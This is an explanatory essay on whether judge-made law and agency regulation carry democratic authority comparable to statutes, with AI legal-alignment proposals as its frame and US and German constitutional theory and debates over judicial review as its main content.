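# The democratic credentials of judge-made law and agency regulation as sources of AI values

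## How courts and agencies make binding law

In a representative democracy, an elected legislature writes the statutes, but courts and government agencies also make binding law. Courts make it when they decide disputes, because later courts follow their decisions. Agencies make it when they issue regulations under powers that a statute gives them. In the United States, voters don't elect federal judges or the heads of federal agencies, although they do vote on many state judges.

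Lawyers and political theorists have long argued over how democratic judge-made law and agency regulation are. The question now matters to artificial intelligence (AI) researchers too, because some of them propose that AI systems take their constraints or values from law, on the ground that in a democracy accountable institutions make it. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, define legal alignment as designing AI systems to follow legal rules, principles and methods, and they attribute its advantages mainly to the public legitimacy of law. This reasoning applies most easily to statutes. Whether it also applies to a precedent or an agency rule depends on its democratic credentials, meaning the grounds for saying that the people it governs authorised it, can change it, or had a fair say in it. A rule with good credentials has a claim to democratic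 deference, which means giving it weight because of how it was made, whether or not one agrees with it.

### Judge-made law

A court mainly settles disputes between particular parties, but its decision becomes law for everyone else through precedent. Lower courts in the same hierarchy must follow the decision, and the court that made it usually does too. The law becomes more detailed as cases accumulate. Kolt and colleagues see this as an advantage, since decided cases are far more concrete than the short documents AI companies have traditionally used to set out how their systems should behave.

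Judge-made law covers common law, binding readings of statutes, and constitutional rulings. Common law is the rules that courts build case by case without a statute, and it includes most of the law of negligence. In MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co. (1916), Donald MacPherson had been hurt when a wheel on his Buick collapsed. He had bought the car from a dealer, and under the older cases a careless manufacturer was generally not liable to a buyer with whom it had no contract. New York's highest court held that Buick owed a duty of care to the people it could expect to use the car. Courts in other states adopted the rule without any legislature having voted on it, and modern product liability law grew from it.

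When a court interprets a statute, it starts from words that a legislature voted on. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to fire someone because of sex, but does not mention sexual orientation. In Bostock v. Clayton County (2020), the Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that an employer who fires a worker for being gay or transgender violates the Act. The text had not changed, but employers across the country now had a duty that some lower courts had ruled did not exist.

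Constitutional rulings rest on judicial review, a court's power to refuse to apply a statute or executive act it finds unlawful or unconstitutional. In Texas v. Johnson (1989), the Supreme Court held that Texas could not punish a protester for burning the American flag, because the First Amendment protects that form of expression. Within months, Congress responded with a Flag Protection Act, which the Court struck down in United States v. Eichman (1990). Supporters of a ban then tried to amend the Constitution, and in 2006 they fell one vote short in the Senate.

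### Regulations, guidance and orders

Congress often writes a statute in general terms and leaves an agency to set the specific requirements. US courts allow this as long as the statute gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. Until 2024, they also accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, a practice known as Chevron deference.

Agencies usually make regulations through notice and comment, a procedure set out in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. According to a 2019 Congressional Research Service report, the agency publishes a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and takes comments from the public. It must answer the significant comments, and it generally waits at least 30 days after publishing the final rule before the rule takes effect. An agency can skip notice and comment if it finds, for good cause, that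 the procedure would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". A regulation made through notice and comment has the "force and effect of law", as the U.S. Supreme Court (2015) repeated in a dispute over overtime pay, so it binds people much as a statute does.

Guidance is an agency's advice to the public on what it takes a statute or regulation to mean. The same overtime dispute, *Perez v. Mortg. Bankers Ass'n*, shows how it differs from a regulation. In 2006 the Department of Labor advised that mortgage-loan officers had no right to overtime pay under the federal wage statute. In 2010 it announced the opposite view without notice and comment, and the lenders' trade association sued. The *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on the case, also titled *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Ass'n*, explains that the federal appeals court in Washington had since 1997 required notice and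 comment for certain changes of interpretation, out of concern that agencies would otherwise use them to change regulations without following that procedure. The requirement rested on that one court's reading of the 1946 Act and had bound federal agencies for 18 years when the Supreme Court rejected it. The Supreme Court held that agencies may issue and revise guidance more easily than regulations, but that in return guidance lacks the force of law.

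When an agency decides a single case, the process is called adjudication and ends in an order. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies how agencies work, contrasts adjudication with rulemaking in *Administrative Procedure Act*, its guide to the statute. It says that rulemaking concerns the future and policy, while adjudication settles past and present rights and liabilities. Granting or refusing a licence counts as adjudication.

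Agency rulemaking and adjudication overlap. Under the *Administrative Procedure Act*, as reproduced by the National Archives, a "rule" can have "general or particular applicability", and setting future prices is rulemaking, so an agency that sets what one company may charge next year can be making a rule. Agencies may also announce a new policy when deciding a case, as ACUS notes. The National Labor Relations Board, which hears disputes between employers and workers, has made most of its policy this way, so an order against one employer works much like a precedent for others.

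### How much law comes from agencies

The 118th Congress, which sat from January 2023 to January 2025, enacted 274 public laws, according to the National Archives' *Previous Sessions of Congress Public Law Numbers*. Agencies published 3,018 final rules in 2023 and 3,248 in 2024, according to the Federal Register's *Category Statistics*. That is about 23 rules for every law.

The gap between the number of laws Congress enacts and the number of final rules agencies issue widened in 2025. The National Archives' *119th Congress* records 72 laws enacted in the session that began that January, while agencies issued 2,441 final rules. By November 23, 2026, the 119th Congress had enacted 149 laws in total, according to figures in the National Archives' *Public Laws*. In July 2026, two bills became law, while the Yale Journal on Regulation's *Recent Rulemakings Reviewed* (2026) counted 287 final rules.

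Agencies have slowed down, from more than 7,000 final rules a year in the late 1970s to about 4,600 a year in 1999 and 2000, but Congress has slowed down more. The Congress of 1999 and 2000 enacted 580 laws, more than twice as many as the 118th, and agencies then published about 16 final rules for each law.

These counts exaggerate the agencies' share of important lawmaking. One rule cited by the Congressional Research Service kept boats away from a fireworks display on the Ohio River for two and a half hours one evening in June 2019. The total also includes rules that repeal other rules, and can include notices of public meetings. The George Washington University Regulatory Studies Center's *Reviewing the Second Trump Administration's First Year with RegStats* (2026) counted only 129 "economically significant" rules in 2024 and 44 in 2025 (broadly, those with yearly effects of at least $100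 million). The count of public laws is similarly inflated. One of those enacted in 2026 renames a visitor centre in Casper, Wyoming, and a single spending act fills half of that session's pages up to late November. Agencies clearly write more binding rules than Congress does, but the ratio of 23 to 1 is a poor measure of their relative importance.

Judge-made law is harder to count at all, since one opinion may settle several points of law and the next may settle none.

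### Who can reverse each kind of law

The kinds of law differ most sharply in what it takes to undo them.

| Kind of law | Can an ordinary statute undo it? | Who else can reverse it, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Common law rule | Yes, usually a state statute | The same court or a higher one, by overruling the precedent |
| Court's reading of a statute | Yes; lawyers call this an override | The same court or a higher one, by adopting a new reading |
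| Constitutional ruling | No | Congress and the states, by amending the Constitution; the Supreme Court, by changing its mind |
| Regulation | Yes | The agency, by a new rulemaking; a court, if it finds the rule unlawful |
| Agency guidance | Yes | The agency, without notice and comment; a court, by reading the law differently |
| Agency order in one case | Yes, for future cases | A court on review; the agency, by taking a different line in a later case |

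Constitutional rulings are harder to overturn than other rulings, because doing so takes a constitutional amendment or a reversal by the Supreme Court itself. An amendment normally needs the approval of two-thirds of both houses of Congress and then three-quarters of the states. The Sixteenth Amendment allowed a federal income tax in 1913, 18 years after the Court had blocked one. The Court has also reversed its own rulings, as in 2022, when it withdrew the constitutional right to abortion that it had recognised in 1973. Voters can influence such reversals only slowly, through the presidents and senators who choose the justices.

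An ordinary statute is also hard to pass. It needs a majority in both houses and the president's signature, or two-thirds of each house to override a veto, and most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to reach a final vote. Congress has made it easier to cancel regulations. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, it can cancel a recent rule by a resolution that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. The president must still sign the resolution, and presidents seldom cancel their own agencies' rules, so the Act is useful mostly just after a change of president. The Congressional Research Service found that Congress cancelled 16 rules under the Act in 2017 and 2018, having last used it to cancel a rule in 2001. The Independent reported, before the final count for the 2025 session, that most of the laws passed up to then were such resolutions. Another resolution, signed on April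 27, 2026, cancelled a Bureau of Land Management order on federal land in Minnesota.

Congress uses its power to correct agencies in bursts. It cannot review everything that courts and agencies produce, so a rule may remain in force because legislators approve of it or because they never looked at it.

How much of an obstacle constitutional rulings present depends partly on how a country designs its legal system. British courts cannot set aside an Act of Parliament. They can declare that one conflicts with the European Convention on Human Rights, but Parliament then decides whether to change it. The Dutch constitution forbids judges to rule on whether statutes are constitutional.

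### What "democratic" can mean

People who call a law democratic may mean different things. One is that elected officials authorised it. A statute meets this test directly, because elected legislators voted on its words. A regulation meets it indirectly, because legislators voted to give an agency the power to write it. A federal court's common law and constitutional rulings have weaker authorisation. An elected president nominated the judges and elected senators confirmed them, but no elected official voted on the rule.

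Or they may mean that elected officials can correct the law, which is the subject of the table. The rule in MacPherson does well by this standard, even though no legislature asked for it, because New York's legislature could have abolished it at any time since 1916. The flag-burning decision does badly, because its opponents in Congress tried to overturn it and failed.

A law may also be democratic in the sense that it matches what the public wants. Whether it does is more an empirical question than a legal one, and statutes can fail this test too. The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 makes it a federal crime to possess marijuana for recreation, although most Americans have told Gallup for more than a decade that the drug should be legal. The Act is nonetheless well authorised and fully open to correction. Matching public opinion is also an odd basis for deference, because an unelected ruler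 with good polling could do it, while deference, as defined above, depends on how a rule came about.

A source of law can score well on one of these tests and poorly on another, so two people who disagree about whether judge-made law is democratic may be applying different tests.

### Law as a constraint and law as evidence

The AI proposals also put law to two uses. The first is as a constraint that the system must obey. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes AI agents that serve the people they work for but refuse to take illegal actions on their behalf. Such an agent needs to know which rules are binding, but need not believe that they are wise or popular.

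The other use treats law as evidence of what a society values. In *Law Informs Code*, Nay (2022) describes public law as a "knowledge base" of values that have democratic endorsement, but grants that it partly reflects historical accidents of political power and does not perfectly aggregate citizens' preferences. Kolt and colleagues also acknowledge that law encodes only a small part of a community's values, so they offer compliance with it as a "lower bound" on good conduct.

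The same piece of law can be strong as a constraint and weak as evidence of values, or the reverse. An AI system steering a boat on the Ohio River on the night of the fireworks would have had to obey the Coast Guard's closure, but the closure shows almost nothing about American values beyond a desire to protect people from burning debris. Agency guidance doesn't bind the public, so it adds no constraints, but it is often good evidence of how the officials who enforce a statute understand it.

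It is hard to know what a constitutional ruling is evidence of. Texas v. Johnson, which protected flag burning as free speech, binds every police force in the country. An AI system that took the ruling as a sign of what Americans wanted in 1989 would have been misled, since Congress passed a ban on flag burning by large majorities the same year. The ruling is better evidence of a longer-standing commitment to free speech. The main dispute over judicial review is how far judges can speak for such a commitment against a current majority.

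## The view that all valid law has the same democratic authority

On one view, a statute, a precedent and a regulation all deserve the same democratic deference, because each comes from an institution that acts under a democratic constitution. This view sidesteps the dispute over judicial review. A driver who thinks a traffic regulation is foolish must still comply with it, as with a foolish statute, and may campaign to change either. The view also suits AI developers, because a system that follows it only needs to find out whether a rule is in force.

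The main proposals for legal alignment lean towards this view, but they assume it more than they argue for it. Much of their case for law's legitimacy rests on elected legislatures, yet they would also have AI systems use law made by courts and agencies.

### From enacted law to all law

Nay wants AI developers to align their systems with "democratically endorsed law", and the public law he has in mind includes statutes, regulations and judicial opinions. But his explanation of why law reflects citizens' values is about legislators. Drawing on the legal scholar Richard McAdams, he argues that legislators risk their jobs if they misjudge public opinion, so a statute works like a summary of the polls they relied on, weighted by how much they trusted each one. Federal judges and agency staff do not face that pressure. Nay also writes that legislation and the rules made under it show how citizens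 weigh risks, but his example is a ban on using a phone while driving, which he credits to legislators. He describes regulation as the work of "domain experts", whose expertise may be a good reason to trust a rule but is not the same as public endorsement.

Nay finds statutes the more useful expression of values and uses case law to teach an AI system how to apply a general statute to particular facts. But courts often decide what a statute means in the course of applying it. In one example Nay takes from McAdams, a legislature that bans employment discrimination against LGBT workers may communicate "pervasive attitudes" against the practice. Many state legislatures have passed such bans, but the nationwide ban came from the Supreme Court's reading of the 1964 Act in Bostock. The House had passed a bill to the same effect in 2019, but the Senate never voted on it. An AI system that took the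 federal rule as a sign of how legislators judged public opinion would credit Congress with a decision it had not made.

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that in a republic, law has more legitimacy than any other single repository of values. They quote Justice Neil Gorsuch in support, who wrote that the framers of the US Constitution divided the legislature between bodies with different electorates so that a new law would need the approval of a supermajority of the people's representatives. In the next paragraph they list the authoritative sources of law as the Constitution, statutes, regulations and case law. No supermajority of representatives approved the regulations or the case law. The quotation fits this list especially badly because it comes from Gorsuch's dissent in Gundy v. United States (2019). Congress had let the Attorney General decide how a law on registering sex offenders applied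 to people convicted before it passed, and Gorsuch thought this was unconstitutional. He described what it takes to pass a statute because he wanted to show what is missing when an official makes the rule instead.

Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), which summarises a meeting of more than forty scholars in Cambridge, takes the same step more briefly. It calls "democratically enacted laws" a much more legitimate source of constraints than moral principles from outside the law, then lists constitutions, statutes and case law as examples of authoritative sources. Case law is included even though no legislature enacted it. The list omits regulations, but it is only illustrative.

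Kolt and colleagues rely on more than enactment. They credit law in general with legitimate processes, and write that democratic publics determine, "albeit indirectly", which values govern them. Members of the public can contact legislators, comment on proposed regulations and serve on juries. Many officials must also give reasons, and a court can set aside a US agency's decision if the agency's stated reasons are inadequate. But these features belong to different institutions, and public comment on an agency's regulation does not make a court's precedent more legitimate. A court can set a precedent without consulting anyone except the parties, and jury verdicts create no precedents. Judges usually explain their rulings, but Congress may pass a statute without explaining it.

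*Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law* (Boeglin 2026), by a co-author of that paper, argues that law in democratic countries has a better claim to political legitimacy than any competing set of rules. Unlike that paper, it distinguishes between kinds of law. The claim is strongest for statutes and holds only "to a certain extent" for common law and agency regulations. Boeglin does not specify the extent.

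### Why the step might still be sound

The proposals compare law with its main rival, a set of values chosen by an AI company. In that comparison, the differences between kinds of law may be too small to matter. American voters have some influence, however remote, on who becomes a federal judge and on what the Environmental Protection Agency may do, but they have no vote on who writes an AI company's guidelines. Boeglin lists an unelected Supreme Court and a gerrymandered Congress among the system's democratic shortcomings, but thinks those of other normative theories are much worse. Boeglin argues that the remedy for faults in law is to reform it for everyone, and that it is unclear why AI systems should follow different rules from people. An AI system that ignored regulations because nobody elected the regulators would be doing something no citizen is allowed to do.

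Deferring to statutes alone is also hard, because their words often leave disputes open. Somebody has to decide, for example, what "because of sex" covers. A developer that told an AI system to follow Congress and disregard the courts would have to interpret the statutes itself. Its staff would then be doing the work of judges without having been chosen by elected officials, as the judges were.

These arguments show that precedents and regulations have a better claim than a company's preferences, but not that their claim is as good as a statute's. To show that, defenders of the view must explain how authority passes from voters to people they never elected. O'Keefe and colleagues hint at an explanation when they quote the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who holds that law is legitimate only when its interpreter is "democratically appointed or subject to democratic critique". Being subject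 to critique is a weak condition, since everyone in public life in a free country meets it. Democratic appointment is more demanding, and German constitutional law has a detailed theory of what it involves.

### The chain of authorisation

Under Article 20 of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law of 1949, all state authority comes from the people. They exercise it through elections and other votes, and through separate legislative, executive and judicial bodies. In a 1978 decision about city district councils, the Federal Constitutional Court held that an unbroken "chain of legitimation" must connect the people to every body and official that carries out state tasks. The people need not elect an official directly, as long as the official's authority leads back to them.

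Ernst-Wolfgang Böckenförde, a constitutional scholar who sat on the court from 1983 to 1996, set out what the chain consists of in a 1987 essay on democracy as a constitutional principle. The court came to use much the same scheme. He distinguished three forms of legitimation:

- Functional and institutional legitimation comes from the constitution itself, which establishes the executive and the courts as branches through which the people act.
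- Personal legitimation comes from appointment. Voters elect the parliament, the parliament elects the chancellor, the chancellor picks the ministers, and the ministers appoint officials.
- Substantive legitimation concerns the content of decisions. Parliament provides it by passing statutes that officials and judges must apply, and by holding ministers to account for the officials they direct.

A branch needs personal and substantive legitimation as well as a place in the constitution, which by itself would legitimate anything the branch chose to do. Strong personal legitimation can partly make up for weak substantive legitimation, and vice versa. No minister may tell a German judge how to decide a case, so a judge's substantive legitimation depends on the duty to follow the law. Article 80 provides a separate safeguard for regulations by requiring any statute that empowers the government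 to make them to specify their content, purpose and scope.

The scheme also fits the United States reasonably well. An elected president appoints federal judges and most agency heads with the consent of an elected Senate, and much of the law they apply comes from statutes. Even common law has a link of this kind. New York's constitution of 1777 kept the common law of England in force, subject to changes by the legislature, so the judges who decided MacPherson were developing a body of law that the constitution had adopted. Congress has sometimes invited courts to make law. In 1975 it rejected a detailed list of evidentiary privileges (rules that let people keep certain conversations out of court) and left federal judges to develop the subject case by case. The Supreme Court used this power, given to it by Congress, to protect conversations with psychotherapists in Jaffee v. Redmond (1996).

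Another 1978 decision by the German court, about a fast-breeder nuclear reactor at Kalkar, favours the equal-authority view. The court refused to infer from parliament's direct election that the other branches lack democratic legitimacy, because the constitution had given every branch a share of it. On this reasoning, the people govern themselves partly through judges and regulators who act within the law, and being unelected does not deprive these officials of democratic legitimacy.

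### Authorisation without endorsement

A chain of this kind shows that somebody had the authority to decide. It does not show whether the public endorsed the decision, because the same chain would have supported the opposite one. If two of the six justices in the Bostock majority had voted the other way, federal law would have allowed employers to fire workers for being gay. The presidents who nominated the justices, the senators who confirmed them and the statute they interpreted would have been the same.

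Agencies can reach opposite decisions under the same statute. In 2015 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted net neutrality rules, which restrict internet providers from favouring some traffic over other traffic. It repealed most of them in 2017 and restored them in 2024. Congress did not change the statutory definitions that all three decisions relied on. If a chain of authorisation amounted to endorsement, Americans would have endorsed net neutrality, rejected it and endorsed it again within a decade. A defender of the view can reply that voters had put a new party in the White House before each reversal. That is some evidence that the FCC responds to elections, but few people choose a president for broadband policy. A federal appeals court set the 2024 rules aside in January 2025. The judges and the commissioners could both trace their authority back to voters, but this did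 not show which of them was right.

Nay's phrase "democratically endorsed" is therefore too strong for this argument, which supports only "democratically authorised". Statutes also have a gap between authorisation and endorsement, since voters choose legislators on a handful of issues and may dislike much of what those legislators pass. But the gap is narrower for statutes, because elected legislators voted on the rule itself and have to face voters afterwards.

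The German doctrine also gives equality less support than it first appears to. The Constitutional Court asks whether a decision has a sufficient "level" of legitimation, which implies that legitimation comes in degrees. In the Kalkar case it held that parliament itself must settle fundamental questions, including whether to permit nuclear power at all. It upheld the licensing statute partly because parliament had settled that question in the statute. If a regulation had the same democratic authority as a statute, it would not matter which one settled such questions.

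A later case shows that properly appointing judges is not enough to make their rules legitimate. German employers may use fixed-term contracts without giving a reason, but not for someone they have employed before. In 2011 the Federal Labour Court decided that only jobs within the previous three years counted. The Constitutional Court rejected that reading in 2018 because the legislature had recognisably decided against such a time limit. Nobody doubted that the labour judges held office properly, but their rule failed because it departed from the statute it was supposed to apply. A precedent's legitimacy therefore depends partly on how faithfully it follows enacted law, and an AI system cannot tell this just from the fact that the precedent is in force.

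The chain begins with "the people", which the court took to mean German citizens when it interpreted Article 20 in 1990. It therefore struck down a Hamburg law that let long-term foreign residents vote for the city's district assemblies, although those residents were still subject to the assemblies' decisions. This problem affects statutes as much as precedents and regulations, so it gives no reason to prefer one over another. But it shows that an unbroken chain can satisfy German constitutional law without the consent of everyone a rule governs.

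### The argument from correction

A supporter of equal authority can concede that the public did not endorse each ruling or regulation, and argue instead that the public has the power to change them. Nay comes close to this argument when he compares law with ethics. He writes that law changes formally to reflect the evolving will of citizens, and that people who object to it can complain to their elected representatives. If a legislature can replace any rule it dislikes, perhaps it shares responsibility for every rule it leaves in place, whoever wrote it.

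The argument is strong where a legislature can act easily. In 1964 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the government owed the Burmah Oil Company compensation for installations that British forces had destroyed in 1942 to keep them from the Japanese army. Parliament responded with the War Damage Act 1965, which abolished the right to such compensation for both past and future losses. When a British common law rule survives for decades, it does so even though Parliament could remove it by a simple majority.

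The same argument is weaker in the United States, where a court's reading of a statute can survive without majority support in the Senate. Suppose 45 of the 100 senators support a reading. The Senate's 60-vote threshold would probably have blocked a bill adopting it, but the threshold also stops the 55 opponents from undoing it with an ordinary bill. Whenever between 41 and 59 senators support the reading, neither side has 60 votes, so the court's decision stands whichever way it goes. If the president also supports the reading and vetoes any repeal, 34 senators are enough to protect it, and its survival shows only that its opponents fell short of two-thirds in one chamber.

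The obstacles to passing legislation protect old statutes as well as precedents, and many old statutes would not pass today. But a statute had to overcome those obstacles to become law, while a precedent did not. A recent regulation is somewhat easier for Congress to overturn, because under the Congressional Review Act its opponents do not need 60 votes in the Senate.

Elected bodies have the least power to correct constitutional rulings, and Germany protects some of these rulings even more strongly than the United States does. Amending the German constitution normally takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers, and Article 79 bars amendments to some principles, including human dignity and democracy. A ruling based on those principles can have an unbroken chain of legitimation even though no elected body in the country can overturn it. A rule can therefore satisfy one of the two arguments for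 equal authority but not the other.

The idea of shared responsibility also assumes that a legislature accepts whatever it leaves alone, and its silence can have other causes.

### Whether law is a source of values at all

Some critics of Nay's proposal in the AI safety community raise a more basic objection, that law partially expresses values people already hold and is not itself a source of values. In this respect they see no sharp difference between law and novels or poetry. They point out that law is not always just or humane, and that it varies between countries and even within them, as it does on abortion. A capable AI system could learn what people care about by combining many kinds of evidence, including law, fiction and direct observation, without a legislature's help.

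Nay accepts that law is imperfect but maintains that there is no comparable source of knowledge about what a society wants AI systems to avoid. The nearest alternative, ethics, lacks an agreed test for its theories, settled precedents and a procedure for keeping up with changing views. Nobody has the authority to end an ethical disagreement in a way the losing side will accept, whereas courts can settle legal disputes and legislatures can revise the rules. The critics answer that this describes democratic law at its best, but AI developers have to work with law as it exists. Nay's own caveats partly support them. He warns that court and agency records can contain political bias even where the institutions are supposed to be independent, and that growing polarisation could make laws reflect citizens' values less well.

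Much of the disagreement depends on whether a "source" of values means evidence or a constraint. If it means evidence, the critics have the better case. Law is then one sign among many of what people value, and its democratic origin doesn't guarantee that it is the best one. A decent poll reveals more about American attitudes to marijuana than the Controlled Substances Act does. Nay objects that polls cover only mainstream issues, are unavailable at the local level and depend heavily on how the questions are worded. These are fair objections to the coverage and accuracy of polls, but they don't concern legitimacy.

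If a source of AI values means a constraint, with authority to settle what people may do, Nay has the better case. People may learn more from a novel than from a statute about how to treat one another, but nobody has a duty to obey a novel. Treating law as a constraint can also accommodate the variation that troubles the critics. Texas and California have very different abortion laws. An AI system that treated both as evidence of American values would get contradictory answers, while one that treated them as constraints would only have to work out which state's law applied.

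The same distinction limits the claim that all valid law has equal democratic authority. An AI system has good reason to obey valid regulations as strictly as statutes, but as evidence of public values, the kinds of law differ because they reflect the judgments of different people. A statute reflects a bargain among legislators who must face voters, a regulation reflects the views of an agency's leaders and staff, and a Supreme Court precedent may reflect the views of five judges.

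## The case against lawmaking by judges

Critics of judicial lawmaking object mainly to judges' power to set aside laws that elected representatives have passed. They rarely deny that judges hold office lawfully. Their objection is strongest against constitutional rulings, which no ordinary statute can reverse.

### The countermajoritarian difficulty

Alexander Bickel, a Yale law professor, gave the problem its usual name, the countermajoritarian difficulty, in *The Least Dangerous Branch* (1962). When the Supreme Court strikes down a statute, he wrote, it "thwarts the will of representatives of the actual people of the here and now". He accepted that legislatures represent the majority imperfectly, but still called judicial review a "deviant institution" in American democracy.

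James Bradley Thayer, who taught law at Harvard, argued in 1893 that courts should strike down a statute only when the legislature had made a clear mistake. A constitution often has several reasonable readings, and Thayer thought the legislature could choose among them. A judge who followed his rule would sometimes uphold a law he thought unconstitutional. In Texas v. Johnson, the Supreme Court voted five to four to protect flag burning, so it is hard to say that Texas had made a clear mistake. Thayer also feared that judicial review would make legislators careless about constitutional limits, because they could leave the subject to the courts.

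Bickel admired this restraint but wanted the Court to do more than correct obvious errors. He thought a government should serve lasting principles as well as immediate wants, and that legislators under pressure tend to neglect the principles. Judges have the time, training and independence to think them through, and they see how a law works after it takes effect. But a court that applied principle to every dispute would leave too little room for politics, so Bickel wanted the Court to often decline to rule. It could refuse to hear an appeal, or find that the person suing had no personal stake in the case. He called such techniques the "passive virtues".

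The passive virtues can leave injustices in place. In 1955 and 1956, soon after ruling against segregated schools, the Court avoided a decision on Virginia's ban on interracial marriage in Naim v. Naim. Virginia's courts had annulled the Naims' marriage, and the annulment stood. The Court did not strike down such bans until 1967. Gerald Gunther, another constitutional scholar, complained in 1964 that Bickel was demanding total loyalty to principle, but only a fifth of the time. The passive virtues make clashes between judges and legislators rarer, but they do not justify letting judges win the clashes that remain.

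### The argument from disagreement about rights

In *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (2006), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron restates Bickel's difficulty in a form that does not depend on whether particular rulings were good or bad. He argues against "strong" judicial review, in which courts can refuse to apply a statute because it violates rights, but not against the weaker British kind, which leaves the decision to Parliament.

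The argument applies to a society that meets four conditions:

- Its democratic institutions work reasonably well, and all adults can vote for the legislature.
- Its courts also work reasonably well. They are independent and mostly unelected, and they decide disputes that other people bring to them.
- Most citizens and officials take individual and minority rights seriously.
- They nevertheless disagree, in good faith and on important matters, about what those rights require.

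The fourth condition creates the problem. Two people may both value free speech but disagree about whether it covers burning a flag. The First Amendment is relevant to their dispute but does not settle it. They need a procedure that each can accept even when losing. A rule that statutes stand unless they violate rights would be useless, because they disagree about which statutes violate rights.

Waldron considers two kinds of reason for choosing a procedure. Outcome-related reasons concern which procedure is more likely to reach the right answer about rights, while process-related reasons concern who has a claim to take part, whatever the answer.

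Defenders of courts usually argue that judges reach better outcomes. They say that judges see how a law affects a particular person, but Waldron replies that by the time a case reaches a high court, the person gets little attention and the lawyers are mostly arguing about general rules. Defenders also say that a written bill of rights helps judges focus. Waldron thinks it distracts them, because they end up debating old phrases and theories of interpretation.

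A third claim is that judges must give reasons. Legislators give reasons too, and Waldron thinks theirs are often more relevant. The Supreme Court's opinion in Roe v. Wade, the 1973 abortion decision, runs to about fifty pages, but only a few paragraphs address the moral questions. When the House of Commons debated a bill to liberalise abortion law in 1966, members discussed those questions for about a hundred pages of the official record, and even opponents of the bill who expected to lose praised the debate. Waldron is comparing a legislature at its best with an opinion that many supporters of abortion rights consider poorly argued. But the example is good enough for his argument, which requires only that the outcome-related reasons be inconclusive.

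Waldron's argument relies more on the process-related reasons. He imagines a citizen on the losing side who asks why these legislators got to decide, and why those who shared the citizen's view did not get more weight. Suppose the citizen opposed the Flag Protection Act of 1989, which passed the House 380 to 38 and the Senate 91 to 9. Congress can answer that the citizen had a vote in choosing its members, as everyone else did, and that majority voting gives each member's view equal weight.

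A supporter of the Act could ask the same questions after United States v. Eichman, in which the justices struck it down by five votes to four. The justices can answer that elected politicians chose them, but Waldron calls this "staggeringly inadequate" when legislators face regular elections. They have even less to say about why five votes should beat four. Unlike legislators, they can't claim to count as equals on the ground that they represent equal citizens, because they don't represent anyone.

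A court could defend majority voting among its judges as a way of finding the truth. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet proved that if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority is more reliable than a single voter, and larger groups are more reliable still. If each voter is right 60 percent of the time, a majority of nine is right about 73 percent of the time, and a majority of 535, the size of Congress, is almost always right. As Waldron points out, this favours the legislature, but the result depends on the assumptions. If each legislator is right only 51 percent of the time, a majority of 535 is right about 68 percent of the time, less often than a majority of nine justices who are each right 60 percent of the time. Members of a party also tend to vote together, so their judgments are far from independent.

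Defenders of judicial review sometimes argue that the public can amend the constitution, so its failure to do so amounts to consent. Waldron answers that this does not explain why the judges' view should be the default, which everyone else needs a supermajority to change. In 2006, the flag desecration amendment failed in the Senate by 66 votes to 34, one short of the required two-thirds.

He also rejects the common worry about a tyranny of the majority. Losing a vote about rights is not oppression in itself. The danger arises when the people who lose the vote are also the people whose rights are at stake, and he thinks this is uncommon in a society that meets his conditions. Men and women, for example, are on both sides of the abortion dispute. He concludes that the legislature should have the last word in such a society.

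### Where the conditions fail

Waldron himself says that his argument against judicial review does not hold if a legislature is badly unrepresentative or most people care little about minority rights. Even then, the case for judicial review depends on whether the courts would do any better, and judges may share the legislators' prejudices.

Waldron takes most seriously the case of a "discrete and insular" minority. The phrase comes from a 1938 Supreme Court footnote that John Hart Ely later built into a theory of judicial review. Prejudice isolates such a group so thoroughly that it cannot form alliances with other voters. Judges may be able to protect it at less risk to their careers than politicians could. But this assumes that elites sympathise with the minority more than the public does, an empirical claim that Waldron thinks is sometimes false.

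The segregated South failed the conditions because its states kept most Black citizens from voting. The Supreme Court ruled against school segregation in Brown v. Board of Education in 1954, but ten years later only about one in a hundred Black children in the former Confederate states attended school with white children. Waldron concludes that minorities in the end needed strong federal legislation, which came with the Civil Rights Act. That is a fair account of what changed the schools, but it gives no reason to think the Court should have upheld segregation while Congress did nothing.

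He is noncommittal about whether the United States meets his conditions today, and calls the way it draws electoral districts disgraceful. A country can also meet the conditions on one issue but not on another. The objection is strong against Eichman, where people on both sides could vote and speak, but weak against Brown. Anyone using the objection to decide how much deference constitutional rulings deserve must therefore assess each ruling separately.

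### Whether two vetoes protect rights better than one

Fallon (2008), in *The Core of an Uneasy Case for Judicial Review*, accepts for the sake of argument that courts are no better than legislatures at identifying rights. He still argues that each should be able to veto a law that might violate rights, and compares judicial review to a federal criminal trial, where a jury can convict only if every member is convinced beyond a reasonable doubt. Majority voting on a lower standard of proof would produce fewer mistakes overall but convict more innocent people, which is the worse kind of mistake. Requiring both the legislature and the courts to approve a law is justified in the same way if violating a right is worse than protecting one too generously.

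The argument rests on four premises. The first is that courts notice some violations that legislators miss, perhaps because they see particular facts or know how earlier generations understood a right. The second is that passing laws endangers rights more often than failing to pass them. The third is that some rights matter more than other claims, including the majority's claim to govern itself. The fourth is that overprotecting rights does less harm than judicial review prevents. Fallon thinks these premises hold in most Western democracies but does not try to prove it, which is why he calls his case uneasy.

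The premise about passing laws is the most open to objection. In Dred Scott v. Sandford (1857), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not forbid slavery in federal territories, so the judges' veto protected slaveholders from a law that would have protected enslaved people. Fallon responds that the argument does not cover laws that protect one group's fundamental rights without threatening another's, or disputes in which protecting one right too much means protecting another too little. These are large exceptions, because both sides in many of the most bitter constitutional disputes say they are defending rights.

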